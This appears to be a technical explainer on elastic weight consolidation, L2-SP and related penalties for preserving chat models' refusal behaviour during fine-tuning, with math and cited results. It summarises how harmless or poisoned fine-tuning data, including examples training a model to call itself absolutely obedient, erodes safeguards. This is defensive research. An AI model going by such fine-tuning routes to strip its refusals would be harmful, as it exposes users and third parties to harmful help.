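# Elastic weight consolidation and L2-SP as anchors for aligned model behavior

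## What further training does to an aligned model, and what an anchor penalty is

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and L2-SP are methods for training a neural network further while keeping its weights close to the ones it already has. Both add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the weights move away from a saved starting point. Researchers first used EWC to let one network learn several tasks in turn, and L2-SP to adapt pretrained image classifiers to smaller datasets. Some have since tried such penalties on language models because chat models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse less reliably after further training on other data, even if that data contains nothing harmful.

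A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its output depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pretraining sets the weights using a large body of text. Alignment training then adjusts them, through examples of good answers or rewards for preferred ones, so that the model follows most instructions and declines some. The aligned checkpoint, θ₀, is the set of weights saved at the end of alignment training.

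Fine-tuning continues the training from θ₀ on a new and usually much smaller dataset. It works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the answers in the data. The usual loss is the average negative log-probability of those answers:

L(θ) = −average of log p_θ(answer | prompt)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope:

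θ ← θ − η · gradient of L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, a weight whose slope is 2 goes down by 0.02. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. At the bottom of a valley, the slope is zero, and a move of size d raises the loss by about ½cd², where c is the curvature. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 where the curvature is 100, and by about 0.005 where it is 1.

This loss measures refusal only if the data contains refusals. Without them, two training steps that improve the new answers equally reduce the loss by the same amount, even if one also damages how the model handles harmful requests.

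### How much refusal wears away

The most common measure of the damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully, usually as judged by a second model. A model can reach a low ASR by refusing too much, so careful studies also track how often it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (over-refusal), such as "How do I kill a computer process?"

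Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, on grade-school math problems. Its math accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. Its refusal of harmful prompts fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, averaged over five training runs, and its refusal of harmless prompts fell from 19.8% to 7.3%. The second drop was welcome. The gap between the two refusal rates shrank by only two points, from 75.7 to 73.7, so the model became more likely to answer both kinds of prompt but only slightly worse at telling them apart.

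The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after the same math training. It refused only 49.6% after training with the same recipe on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on Alpaca for a single pass, then had GPT-4 grade each model's answers to 330 harmful instructions. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, which they attributed to larger and less stable updates. They also named regularized fine-tuning as a possible remedy, citing the original EWC paper, but did not examine it.

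Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters and already restrains the update somewhat. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072. LoRA delays the erosion of safety, but training on enough harmless data still causes it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose ASR began at 6.2%. After 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR was 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA, but after 5,000 examples the LoRA figure had risen to 44.8%. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, likewise found that LoRA training on Alpaca took Llama-2-chat-7B from no harmful responses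 to 23.7% at rank 16 and 31.7% at rank 32.

### Why harmless data weakens refusal

Qi and colleagues offered two explanations without choosing between them. The model may forget its alignment, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for helpfulness reduces harmlessness. Heimann and Jacob found that both refusal rates fell in parallel, which fits the second explanation fairly well.

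Filtering the harmless data by gradient reduces the damage to refusal, but a developer could not rely on it. Guo and colleagues tested whether a few examples whose gradients conflict with refusal cause most of the damage. They trained on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful training data, and the ASR still reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for 100 random examples.

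They argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the last stage, where that recognition turns into a refusal. The best evidence is that refusal returns easily. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. In a variant of the model with 10,000 extra refusals in its alignment training, starting each answer with an apology cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%. They also copied the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which recovered 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence, because the final layer's activations almost entirely determine the next token anyway.

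Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trace the weakness to what the original alignment training teaches. In their sample, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions opened with the same few words. When they trained a model on one fixed refusal, it learned the sentence within about 100 steps, roughly as fast as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. Such stock phrases have little connection to the content of the request, and later training easily overwrites them. Refusals that explained the particular harm lasted better, though they eroded too.

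The explanation most relevant to anchor penalties is geometric. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how fine-tuning on math could damage refusal even if the first steps barely affect it. Refusal appears to be sensitive to only a few of the billions of independent directions in which a model's weights can move, so the first steps may miss those directions almost entirely. But the gradient changes as the model moves, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the path into them. Under the paper's conditions, movement along the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that movement, and so at least with the fourth power of time. The theorem covers only early training, and its simplest version assumes an aligned checkpoint that already matches the ideal answers exactly. If it describes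 real models even roughly, the direction in which the weights move matters as much as the distance, and a check on the first few updates would be falsely reassuring.

### Alignment as the old task

Catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills when it is trained on new ones, was known long before developers began aligning chatbots. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which introduced EWC, describes the problem with two tasks. A network learns task A, then trains on task B alone. The weights that mattered for A change to serve B, and performance on A collapses. Mixing data from both tasks prevents this but requires the data from A, and a developer who downloads an open-weight chat model seldom has its alignment data.

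*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to alignment, with safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. The aim is to lower the loss on the customer's data while keeping the loss on the safety data roughly unchanged. Retention is how much of the earlier behavior survives, and new-task performance is how well the model learns what the customer wanted.

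Losing alignment during further training resembles forgetting in one respect, since the model learns alignment first and the new task second, and the second stage gives it no practice in the first. Order also seems to matter, as forgetting would predict. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when task training followed safety training than when it came first. A remedy may be possible. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that when a network has far more weights than it needs, many settings of those weights perform equally well, so a good solution for the new task probably exists close to the old one.

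The comparison fits less well when the customer's data is poisoned, meaning that it includes harmful requests with compliant answers. On those prompts the old task calls for a refusal and the new task calls for an answer, so the training directly reverses the old behavior instead of overwriting it by accident. A penalty can slow this change, but no setting of the weights satisfies both tasks. Qi and colleagues used ten such examples to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. An intermediate case, harder to classify, used ten examples with no harmful content to train the same model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. After ten passes, the rate rose from 0% to 87.3%.

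Refusal behaves somewhat differently from other old tasks, even when the new training data is harmless. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on science questions and then on 100 Alpaca examples, and its science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. Training on the same 100 examples raised the attack success rate of their safety-trained versions from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Asif and Amiri (2026) argue in *RefusalGuard* that generic forgetting alone does not adequately explain the loss of refusal, because fine-tuning displaces the particular internal structures that produce it. However, their evidence for this mechanism comes from training on ten harmful examples, which would be expected to attack refusal directly, so it provides little evidence about training on harmless data.

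### The two penalties

An anchor penalty is a term added to the training loss that grows as the weights move away from a reference point, here the aligned checkpoint:

total loss = loss on the new data + penalty for leaving θ₀

L2-SP, whose last letters stand for "starting point", penalizes every weight equally:

(α/2) · Σ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the weights, θ₀ᵢ is the value of weight i in the aligned checkpoint, and α sets the strength. EWC multiplies each term by an estimate of how much that weight matters:

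(λ/2) · ΣFᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, which is the expected squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's own outputs. Fᵢ is large when a small change in the weight changes those outputs a lot. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for the weights that matter more.

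Suppose training moves two weights by 0.1 each, and their Fisher values are 100 and 0.01. With α and λ both set to 1, L2-SP adds 0.005 to the loss for each weight. EWC adds 0.5 for the first and 0.00005 for the second, so the second can change to fit the new task with almost no penalty.

In both formulas, a strength of zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large one stops the model from learning anything. An anchor preserves the checkpoint's flaws as well as its good behavior. For example, a strong enough anchor would tend to prevent the drop in over-refusal that Heimann and Jacob saw.

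### Penalizing weights and penalizing outputs

L2-SP and EWC limit changes in the weights, but what developers care about is the model's behavior, and one can penalize changes in that directly. The standard tool is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

An output penalty adds to the loss the divergence from the aligned model's output probabilities to the fine-tuned model's, averaged over a set of prompts. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. If the aligned model refuses a prompt with probability 0.95 and the fine-tuned model refuses it with probability 0.60, the divergence is about 0.33. Bach and Tran use a narrower version that penalizes squared changes in the raw scores the model gives to words typical of refusals, such as "cannot".

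A toy model shows how penalties on weights differ from penalties on outputs. Let the output be the product of two weights, with values 2 and 3 at the checkpoint. Changing them to 3 and 2 leaves the output at 6, so an output penalty is zero, while L2-SP and EWC both penalize the change. Conversely, a very small change in a weight can change the output a lot, and L2-SP penalizes it only slightly. Output penalties directly constrain the model only on the prompts used to compute them, so a penalty computed on a customer's math problems does not directly constrain how the model answers a request for malware.

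Several recent papers favor penalizing changes in a model's outputs over changes in its weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task predicts forgetting across training methods. It accounted for 71% of the variation in the language-model experiments, while the size of the weight change was not a consistent predictor. The experiments tested general abilities but not refusal. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) explains that a KL penalty has an advantage in protecting stored facts because a limit on the size of an update protects all facts equally, including those that the new training would never have disturbed. That objection applies most directly to L2-SP. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) explains theoretically how penalties on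 weights can miss interference that appears in the outputs.

The evidence on KL divergence and forgetting is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though it had only six runs for each combination of model and task. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on Qwen3-8B gave no reliable trade-off between retention and new learning. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce new learning without restoring the old abilities.

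Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to weight penalties in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. A layer's output depends on its incoming activations as well as its weights, so they conclude that limiting weight changes alone cannot preserve safety. For a given prompt, though, those activations can change only if weights in earlier layers change, so a tight penalty on every weight restrains both. The objection is stronger against a penalty that is loose or covers only some layers, because small changes can build up through the network.

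Penalties on weights and penalties on outputs are also less distinct than their formulas suggest. Springer and colleagues use the standard result that, for a small change Δθ from the checkpoint's weights, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the full Fisher information matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal of F, so it is a penalty on weights that approximates a penalty on outputs, which L2-SP is not designed to do.

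## L2-SP pulls every weight back equally

A penalty affects training through its gradient. For L2-SP, the gradient of (α/2)·Σ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² with respect to weight i is α(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ), so a step of gradient descent becomes:

θ ← θ − η · gradient of L(θ) − ηα(θ − θ₀)

The last term removes a fraction ηα of the distance between each weight and its value in the aligned checkpoint. With η = 0.01 and α = 1, a weight that has moved by 0.1 goes back by 0.001. The pull is zero at θ₀, so the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

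Ordinary weight decay, which most training recipes include, has the same form as L2-SP with zero in place of θ₀. Its penalty is (α/2)·Σθᵢ² and its gradient is αθᵢ. Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the aligned checkpoint and has risen to 0.52. L2-SP pulls it back toward 0.50 with a strength of 0.02α, while weight decay pulls it toward zero with a strength of 0.52α and keeps pulling after the weight falls below 0.50. Weight decay therefore changes even weights that get no gradient from the new data.

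*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes this problem in an Indian-language model. The developers added tokens to an existing model's vocabulary and tried to freeze the rows for the old tokens by setting their gradients to zero, but weight decay kept shrinking those rows, which drifted by about 4% over 8,000 iterations. The model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense sentence completion, fell from 79.0% to 34.0%. Decay probably caused only part of the loss, because a later run on Indic text alone still reached only 50.0%. The score returned to 79.0% once the developers mixed in a little text in the language they wanted to keep.

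### The case for the starting point as reference

*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) proposed L2-SP as the standard baseline for adapting pretrained image classifiers. Weight decay limits how complex a function a network can learn by pulling its weights toward zero. Zero is a reasonable center when a network trains from scratch, because the developer has no better guess about where good weights lie, but pretrained weights are a better guess. Li and colleagues thought it inconsistent to start from those weights and then use a penalty that pulls the network away from them.

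Their argument also has a Bayesian form, in which minimizing a loss plus a penalty finds the most probable weights given the data and a prior belief about them. L2-SP's prior is a bell curve centered on each weight's starting value, and a larger α makes the curve narrower. Li and colleagues also compared the method to shrinkage estimators in statistics, which pull a noisy estimate toward a reference value and work best when the reference is near the true value. They admitted that the comparison is loose, since a deep network has no single set of true weights.

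With L2-SP, training has to start from the pretrained weights, and the penalty has to pull the model back toward those same weights. Grachten and Chacón (2017) used the same penalty but started training from random weights, and concluded that the result behaved much like training from scratch.

Some new tasks need new parts. A network pretrained on ImageNet's general object categories needs a new final layer before it can sort dogs into 120 breeds, and that layer has no earlier values to return to. Li and colleagues gave it ordinary weight decay with a separate strength, β:

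(α/2) · Σ over inherited weights (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² + (β/2) · Σ over new weights θᵢ²

Cross-validation of the two penalty strengths gave β = 0.01 every time but different values of α. The β term applies only to new weights, so it disappears when a chat model trains on more chat data, which usually adds none. It returns if the developer adds tokens to the vocabulary or an output layer for classifying text.

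Li and colleagues chose L2-SP to improve accuracy on the new task when training examples were scarce, though it also reduced forgetting of the original task. Someone protecting alignment cares more about preventing that forgetting than about accuracy on the new task.

### How far the weights travel

Consider one direction in which the weights can move, and suppose that the new task's loss along it is a simple valley with curvature h and its lowest point at θ*. The total loss is then, up to a constant:

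½h(θ − θ*)² + ½α(θ − θ₀)²

At the minimum the two slopes cancel:

h(θ − θ*) + α(θ − θ₀) = 0

Rearranging gives the distance traveled:

θ − θ₀ = h/(h + α) · (θ* − θ₀)

The weights move a fraction h/(h + α) of the way from the aligned checkpoint to the task's optimum. With α = 1, they move halfway along a direction of curvature 1 and about 1% of the way along a direction of curvature 0.01. The result extends to a whole network if its loss is roughly quadratic, because the loss then splits into independent one-dimensional quadratics along a set of perpendicular directions. L2-SP penalizes movement equally in all directions, so its penalty splits along the same directions.

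Ordinary weight decay gives the same fraction, but measured from zero rather than from the starting weights. Where the new task has a curvature of 0.01, the weights end up at about 1% of their optimal value, which erases most of what pretraining and alignment had stored there. L2-SP leaves those weights almost unchanged.

For alignment, the weakness of L2-SP is that the fraction of the distance the weights move toward the new task's optimum depends only on h, which comes from the new task, and α, which the developer picks. L2-SP blocks movement that barely helps the new task, whether or not that movement would have harmed refusal. Suppose the task has curvature 1 along two directions, and refusal is very sensitive to movement along one and unaffected by movement along the other. With α = 1, the weights move half the distance along both. Raising α to 9 limits them to a tenth of the distance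 along both, so the model also loses 81% of the possible improvement on the new task along the harmless direction.

Moderate penalty strengths give a better trade-off. With a quadratic loss, going halfway to the optimum achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. If the damage to refusal grows with the square of the distance, as it should near a well-aligned checkpoint, going halfway also avoids three quarters of the damage. L2-SP should therefore work best when fine-tuning disturbs refusal incidentally, through weight changes that contribute little to the new task. It should work worst on poisoned data, where the harmful examples create high curvature along the directions that control refusal.

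Short training runs have a similar effect without any penalty. With a learning rate of 0.01, 100 steps of plain gradient descent cover 63% of the distance to the minimum in directions where the curvature is 1, and about 1% where it is 0.01. A fair test of L2-SP must therefore compare it with plain fine-tuning that stops earlier or uses a lower learning rate.

In image experiments, a uniform pull reduced accuracy when the new task required larger changes. Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, adapted an ImageNet classifier to several datasets. On general objects, which resemble ImageNet, L2-SP raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.5% over ordinary weight decay. On aircraft models it lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.3%, even though the search had chosen an α one hundredth as large. Applying L2-SP only to the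 lower layers removed this drop.

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned an image model on clip art and tested it on clip art and other kinds of picture. Their strongest L2-SP setting reduced the model's distance from its starting weights from 0.59 to 0.03, but accuracy on clip art fell from 79.9% to 27.3%. They also tested a selective version, which pulls a layer back only when the latest gradient opposes that layer's movement so far. When both methods left the model at a distance of 0.34, the selective version scored 45.3% on the other kinds of picture, while L2-SP scored 41.1%, about the same as with no penalty. So two models equally far from their starting weights can differ noticeably in what they retain.

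The selective rule still relies only on gradients from the new task. *AsFT* (2025) accounts for alignment directly by anchoring updates to a direction in weight space that preserves safety.

### The pull under Adam

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's averaged gradient by the typical recent size of that weight's gradients. If L2-SP is part of the loss, Adam divides its pull too, so the pull is weakest on the weights that get the largest gradients from the new data. For example, if two weights have each moved by 0.01 and α = 1, the penalty adds 0.01 to both gradients. If one weight's gradients are typically around 1 and the other's around 0.1, Adam turns these equal pulls into 0.01 and 0.1.

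Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, identified this problem for ordinary weight decay and proved that no choice of penalty strength corrects it. Their remedy, AdamW, keeps the decay out of the loss and applies it separately. The same change works for L2-SP. In the version that Tian and colleagues give, Adam first takes its usual step on the task loss, arriving at θ̃, and the pull follows:

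θ ← θ̃ − ηα(θ̃ − θ₀)

The pull has no effect when ηα is 0 and returns the model to the aligned checkpoint when ηα is 1. A stricter version would measure the distance before Adam's step, but measuring it afterward only lowers the learning rate slightly, multiplying it by 1 − ηα. The developer also has to switch off AdamW's built-in decay, which would otherwise keep pulling the weights toward zero.

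Decoupling also changes the point at which the pull balances the task gradient. A penalty inside the loss leaves that point unchanged, so the fraction h/(h + α) still holds if training runs long enough. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that if Adam's divisors stayed fixed, decoupled decay would match an ordinary penalty with each weight's term multiplied by its divisor. For L2-SP, this means weights with large gradients on the new task are anchored more strongly. This weighting is a little like EWC's, but it comes from the customer's data and has nothing to do with alignment. The divisors change at every step, so the equivalence is only a guide.

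Values of α are not comparable between the two versions, and a value that works well inside the loss may do almost nothing once the pull is decoupled. Under a steady gradient, Adam moves a weight by about η per step. If that weight is 0.001 from its starting value, a decoupled pull with α = 1 moves it back by only 0.001η.

### The pull under LoRA

With LoRA, the product BA is the whole displacement from the checkpoint. The L2-SP penalty is therefore (α/2)‖BA‖², where ‖BA‖² is the sum of the squared entries of BA. Training normally begins with one factor random and the other zero, so BA and the penalty both start at zero.

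Weight decay on A and B separately penalizes ‖A‖² + ‖B‖², which differs from the L2-SP penalty. If each factor is a single number, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, so they change the model identically and L2-SP penalizes them equally. Weight decay penalizes the second pair about 50 times as much. *GPart* (2026) points out that decay on the factors controls only an upper bound on the size of BA. Weight decay also starts shrinking the randomly initialized factor before the model has moved.

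The two penalties favor different kinds of update. Any matrix is a sum of independent components, each with a size called its singular value. L2-SP penalizes the sum of the squares of the update's singular values. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) explain in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* that weight decay on the factors is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the singular values themselves. The squared penalty shrinks small components without removing them, while the plain sum tends to remove them. On a sentiment-classification dataset, Kim and colleagues found that raising the strength of the plain-sum penalty from 0 to 0.01 cut the maximum number of components in the best update from 749 to 3. An update with few components can still do a lot of damage if one of them lies along a direction that refusal is sensitive to.

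Penalizing BA directly takes little compute, because ‖BA‖² equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ). For a rank-16 adapter, BᵀB and AAᵀ are both 16 by 16 matrices, so the computer never has to form the full product BA. Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, call this penalty Frobenius decay. They found it produced better models than decay on the separate factors, though they were training networks with factorized layers, not fine-tuning chat models.

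When a decoupled pull multiplies each LoRA factor by 1 − ηα, it multiplies their product by (1 − ηα)², which shrinks the product roughly twice as much as intended. In *LoRA-Muon*, Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026) correct this by multiplying each factor by √(1 − ηα), so that the existing product is multiplied by exactly 1 − ηα. They knew of no earlier LoRA optimizer that did this.

Tian and colleagues treat L2-SP under LoRA as identical to ordinary training with AdamW, whose weight decay acts on the two factors, B and A. A published result labeled "L2-SP with LoRA" may therefore come from a different penalty than (α/2)‖BA‖².

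### Proximal terms with a moving reference

Optimization researchers use the name "proximal term" for a penalty on the squared distance from a reference point. L2-SP is a proximal term whose reference never changes. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, use one whose reference moves. They consider a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, some of it possibly harmful, and that still has its own alignment data. Their method alternates between the two datasets, and in each phase it minimizes:

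loss on the current dataset + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_last‖²

Here θ_last is the set of weights at the end of the previous phase, and ρ sets the strength. By default, Lisa trains for 100 steps on alignment data and then 900 on the customer's data, with ρ = 1.

Huang and colleagues added the term because simple alternation became unstable when the alignment phases were short. Each phase on customer data moved the model far toward weights that suited only that data, and the loss on the alignment data rose. Their convergence proof requires ρ to exceed a bound on the curvature of the losses. This may help because, in the quadratic model above, h/(h + ρ) is below one half when ρ is larger than every h, so no phase can move the model more than halfway to that phase's optimum.

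Because the reference moves, Lisa does not limit the total distance from the aligned checkpoint. Short moves can add up, and the method relies on the alignment phases to correct the drift. Huang and colleagues also tested the proximal term without alignment phases. They describe this variant as staying close to the initial model, so it is the closest to L2-SP. Its accuracy on the customer's task averaged 87.0%, compared with 94.8% for the full method.

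Their experiments used rank-8 LoRA. They merged the adapter from alignment training into the frozen weights before training a new one on the customer's data. An L2-SP penalty on BA needs the same merge, because otherwise it would pull the weights toward the unaligned model. They report that the extra computation depends on the number of trainable parameters, which suggests that their term acts on the entries of A and B rather than on the product BA.

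### Memory and computation

Full fine-tuning with L2-SP requires an extra copy of the weights as θ₀, which takes 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. LoRA needs no extra copy because BA already represents the displacement from θ₀.

L2-SP adds little computation. Li and colleagues report that it added less than 1% to the operations in a training step of ResNet-101, an image classifier. The share should be even smaller for a language model, because the penalty takes a few operations per weight at each step, while training takes about six per weight for every token in the batch. Adding the proximal term to Lisa's alternating training raised the time for 1,000 steps from 119.2 to 125.1 seconds and memory use from 50.85 to 51.11 GB.

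## EWC pulls harder on the weights that matter

EWC replaces the single strength α in L2-SP with a separate strength λFᵢ for each weight, where Fᵢ measures how much the weight matters to the aligned model's outputs. If the new task's loss has curvature h along a weight, and the weights do not interact, that weight moves a fraction h/(h + λFᵢ) of the way to the task's optimum, compared with h/(h + α) under L2-SP.

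A Bayesian argument and one based on KL divergence both lead to this penalty, but only the Bayesian one assumes that alignment training reached a minimum of its loss. This difference matters for chat models.

### The old posterior as a prior

Kirkpatrick and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. Call the old task's data A and the new task's data B. The posterior is the probability of each setting of the weights given the data, and for both datasets together it satisfies:

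log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The term log p(B | θ) is the negative loss on the new data, summed over the examples. The term log p(θ | A) is the log posterior from the old task, and this posterior serves as the prior for the new one. It contains all the information that A gives about the weights, so a developer who could compute it exactly would no longer need A.

Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Laplace's approximation replaces it with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. The peak is θ₀, and the logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic:

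log p(θ | A) ≈ −½ · ΣPᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² + constant

Pᵢ is the precision of weight i, or one divided by its variance. A precision of 100 means the old data fix the weight to within about 0.1, and a precision of 1 means to within about 1. A full bell curve would also record how the weights vary together, but EWC keeps only the diagonal of the precision matrix. The most probable weights then minimize the loss on B plus ½ΣPᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)². EWC minimizes the same expression with λFᵢ in place of Pᵢ.

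The precision is the curvature of the old task's loss at θ₀. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) approximates it as N·Fᵢ, where N is the number of old examples, and explains that λ takes the place of N. When the new loss is an average over examples instead of a sum, the matching value of λ is the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. With 10,000 alignment examples and 1,000 from the customer, λ would be 10.

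In practice, developers tune λ because they rarely know N and the approximation can err in either direction. Huszár notes that Laplace's method tends to make the bell curve too narrow when data are finite, which makes the penalty too strong. Kutalev and Lapina (2022), in *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues*, mention the opposite error, where the Fisher term underestimates the curvature and makes the penalty too weak.

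The Fisher information has two practical advantages over the curvature itself. It requires only first derivatives, and it can never be negative because it is an average of squares. The curvature of a real network's loss can be negative along some weights, and a penalty with a negative coefficient would reward moving those weights away from θ₀.

The Fisher information and the curvature agree only under certain conditions. Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the Fisher matrix averages the curvature over answers drawn from the model, while the curvature of the training loss averages it over the answers in the data. Huszár therefore assumes that the network predicts the old data almost perfectly. The Bayesian argument also requires that the old loss is a negative log-likelihood, that training has reached a minimum, and that the two datasets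 are independent. Kutalev and Lapina remark that the datasets usually aren't independent.

### Lost behavior as a KL divergence

Let K(θ) be the KL divergence from the aligned model's outputs to the fine-tuned model's, averaged over a set of prompts. At θ₀ the two models agree, so K is zero. A KL divergence is never negative, so θ₀ is a lowest point of K and the slope there is zero. The curvature of K at θ₀ is the Fisher matrix F. For a small displacement Δθ = θ − θ₀, this gives the approximation introduced earlier:

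K(θ) ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ

Keeping only the diagonal of F turns this into the EWC penalty with λ = 1. Martens notes that the quadratic term is the same whichever of the two models comes first in the divergence.

A model with one weight, w, shows why this works. Suppose it refuses a harmful prompt with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise answers it. Raising w increases the log-probability of refusing at a rate of 1 − p and decreases the log-probability of answering at a rate of p. These slopes cancel when averaged over the model's own outputs, since p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. This is true for every p, whether or not the model refuses as often as it should. The average squared slope is F = p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 when p is 0.95.

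If w falls by 0.5, the probability of refusing drops from 0.95 to 0.92. The formula gives a divergence of 0.0059, and the true value is 0.0069. If w falls by 2.54, the probability drops to 0.60, and the formula gives 0.15 where the true value is 0.33. So the formula holds only for small changes, and here it underestimates the divergence caused by a large one.

A limit on K also limits the fall in the refusal rate. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that if the reward on an old task lies between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most √(K/2), where K is measured over whole answers to that task's prompts. Counting a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0 turns this into a bound on the refusal rate. In the one-weight model, K is 0.33, so the bound allows a fall of up to 41 percentage points, and the actual fall is 35. To guarantee a fall of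 no more than 5 points, a developer would have to keep K below 0.005. *TMS* (2026) proves a looser version, √(2K) averaged over prompts, for any score between 0 and 1.

Springer and colleagues tested whether the quadratic score ΔθᵀFΔθ predicts harm. They estimated F from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets. They then computed the score for each fine-tuned model, using a random projection to keep the matrices manageable. With full fine-tuning, the score was much higher for bad medical advice and risky financial advice than for most of the harmless datasets.

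The score predicted the amount of harm less well. Training Qwen3-1.7B on 100 math problems raised its harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, close to the 3.78 from risky financial advice, although the paper reports substantially lower scores for harmless data. The score also did not distinguish a set of Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected because they tend to break safety, and it was not clearly related to harmfulness under LoRA.

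The formula also depends on a good estimate of F. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) found that the formula's predictions differed from measurements on a language model by a factor of 196 to 383, and attributed the gap partly to an estimate of F that was far too low. In EWC, tuning λ corrects any error that multiplies every Fᵢ by the same factor, so only errors in the relative sizes of the Fᵢ do harm.

### Whether an aligned checkpoint is at a minimum

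Supervised training on example refusals comes closest to satisfying the Bayesian argument's assumptions, because its loss is a negative log-likelihood. But a short run may stop well before that loss reaches its minimum.

Reinforcement learning fits less well. Its objective is the average reward for the model's own answers, often with a penalty for moving away from an earlier model, rather than the likelihood of a dataset. Developers also often stop training before the reward peaks, because models learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

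Preference optimization trains a model to favor the better of two answers. In direct preference optimization, a common version, the loss on each pair is −log σ(m), where m is the margin by which the model favors the better answer and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The slope of this loss is −σ(−m), which is −0.047 at a margin of 3 and never reaches zero. If a model can rank every pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so no finite setting of the weights minimizes it. The loss is also based on the likelihood of the preference labels rather than of the answers, so its curvature is not the Fisher information of the model's outputs.

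When the checkpoint is not at a minimum, the old loss has a slope g at θ₀, and a small move changes it by approximately:

gᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

H is the matrix of curvatures. EWC omits the slope term, which can be larger than the curvature term. With a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 1, moving a weight by 0.1 changes the old loss by 0.05 through the slope and by 0.005 through the curvature. The slope's effect can make alignment worse or better, depending on the direction of the move.

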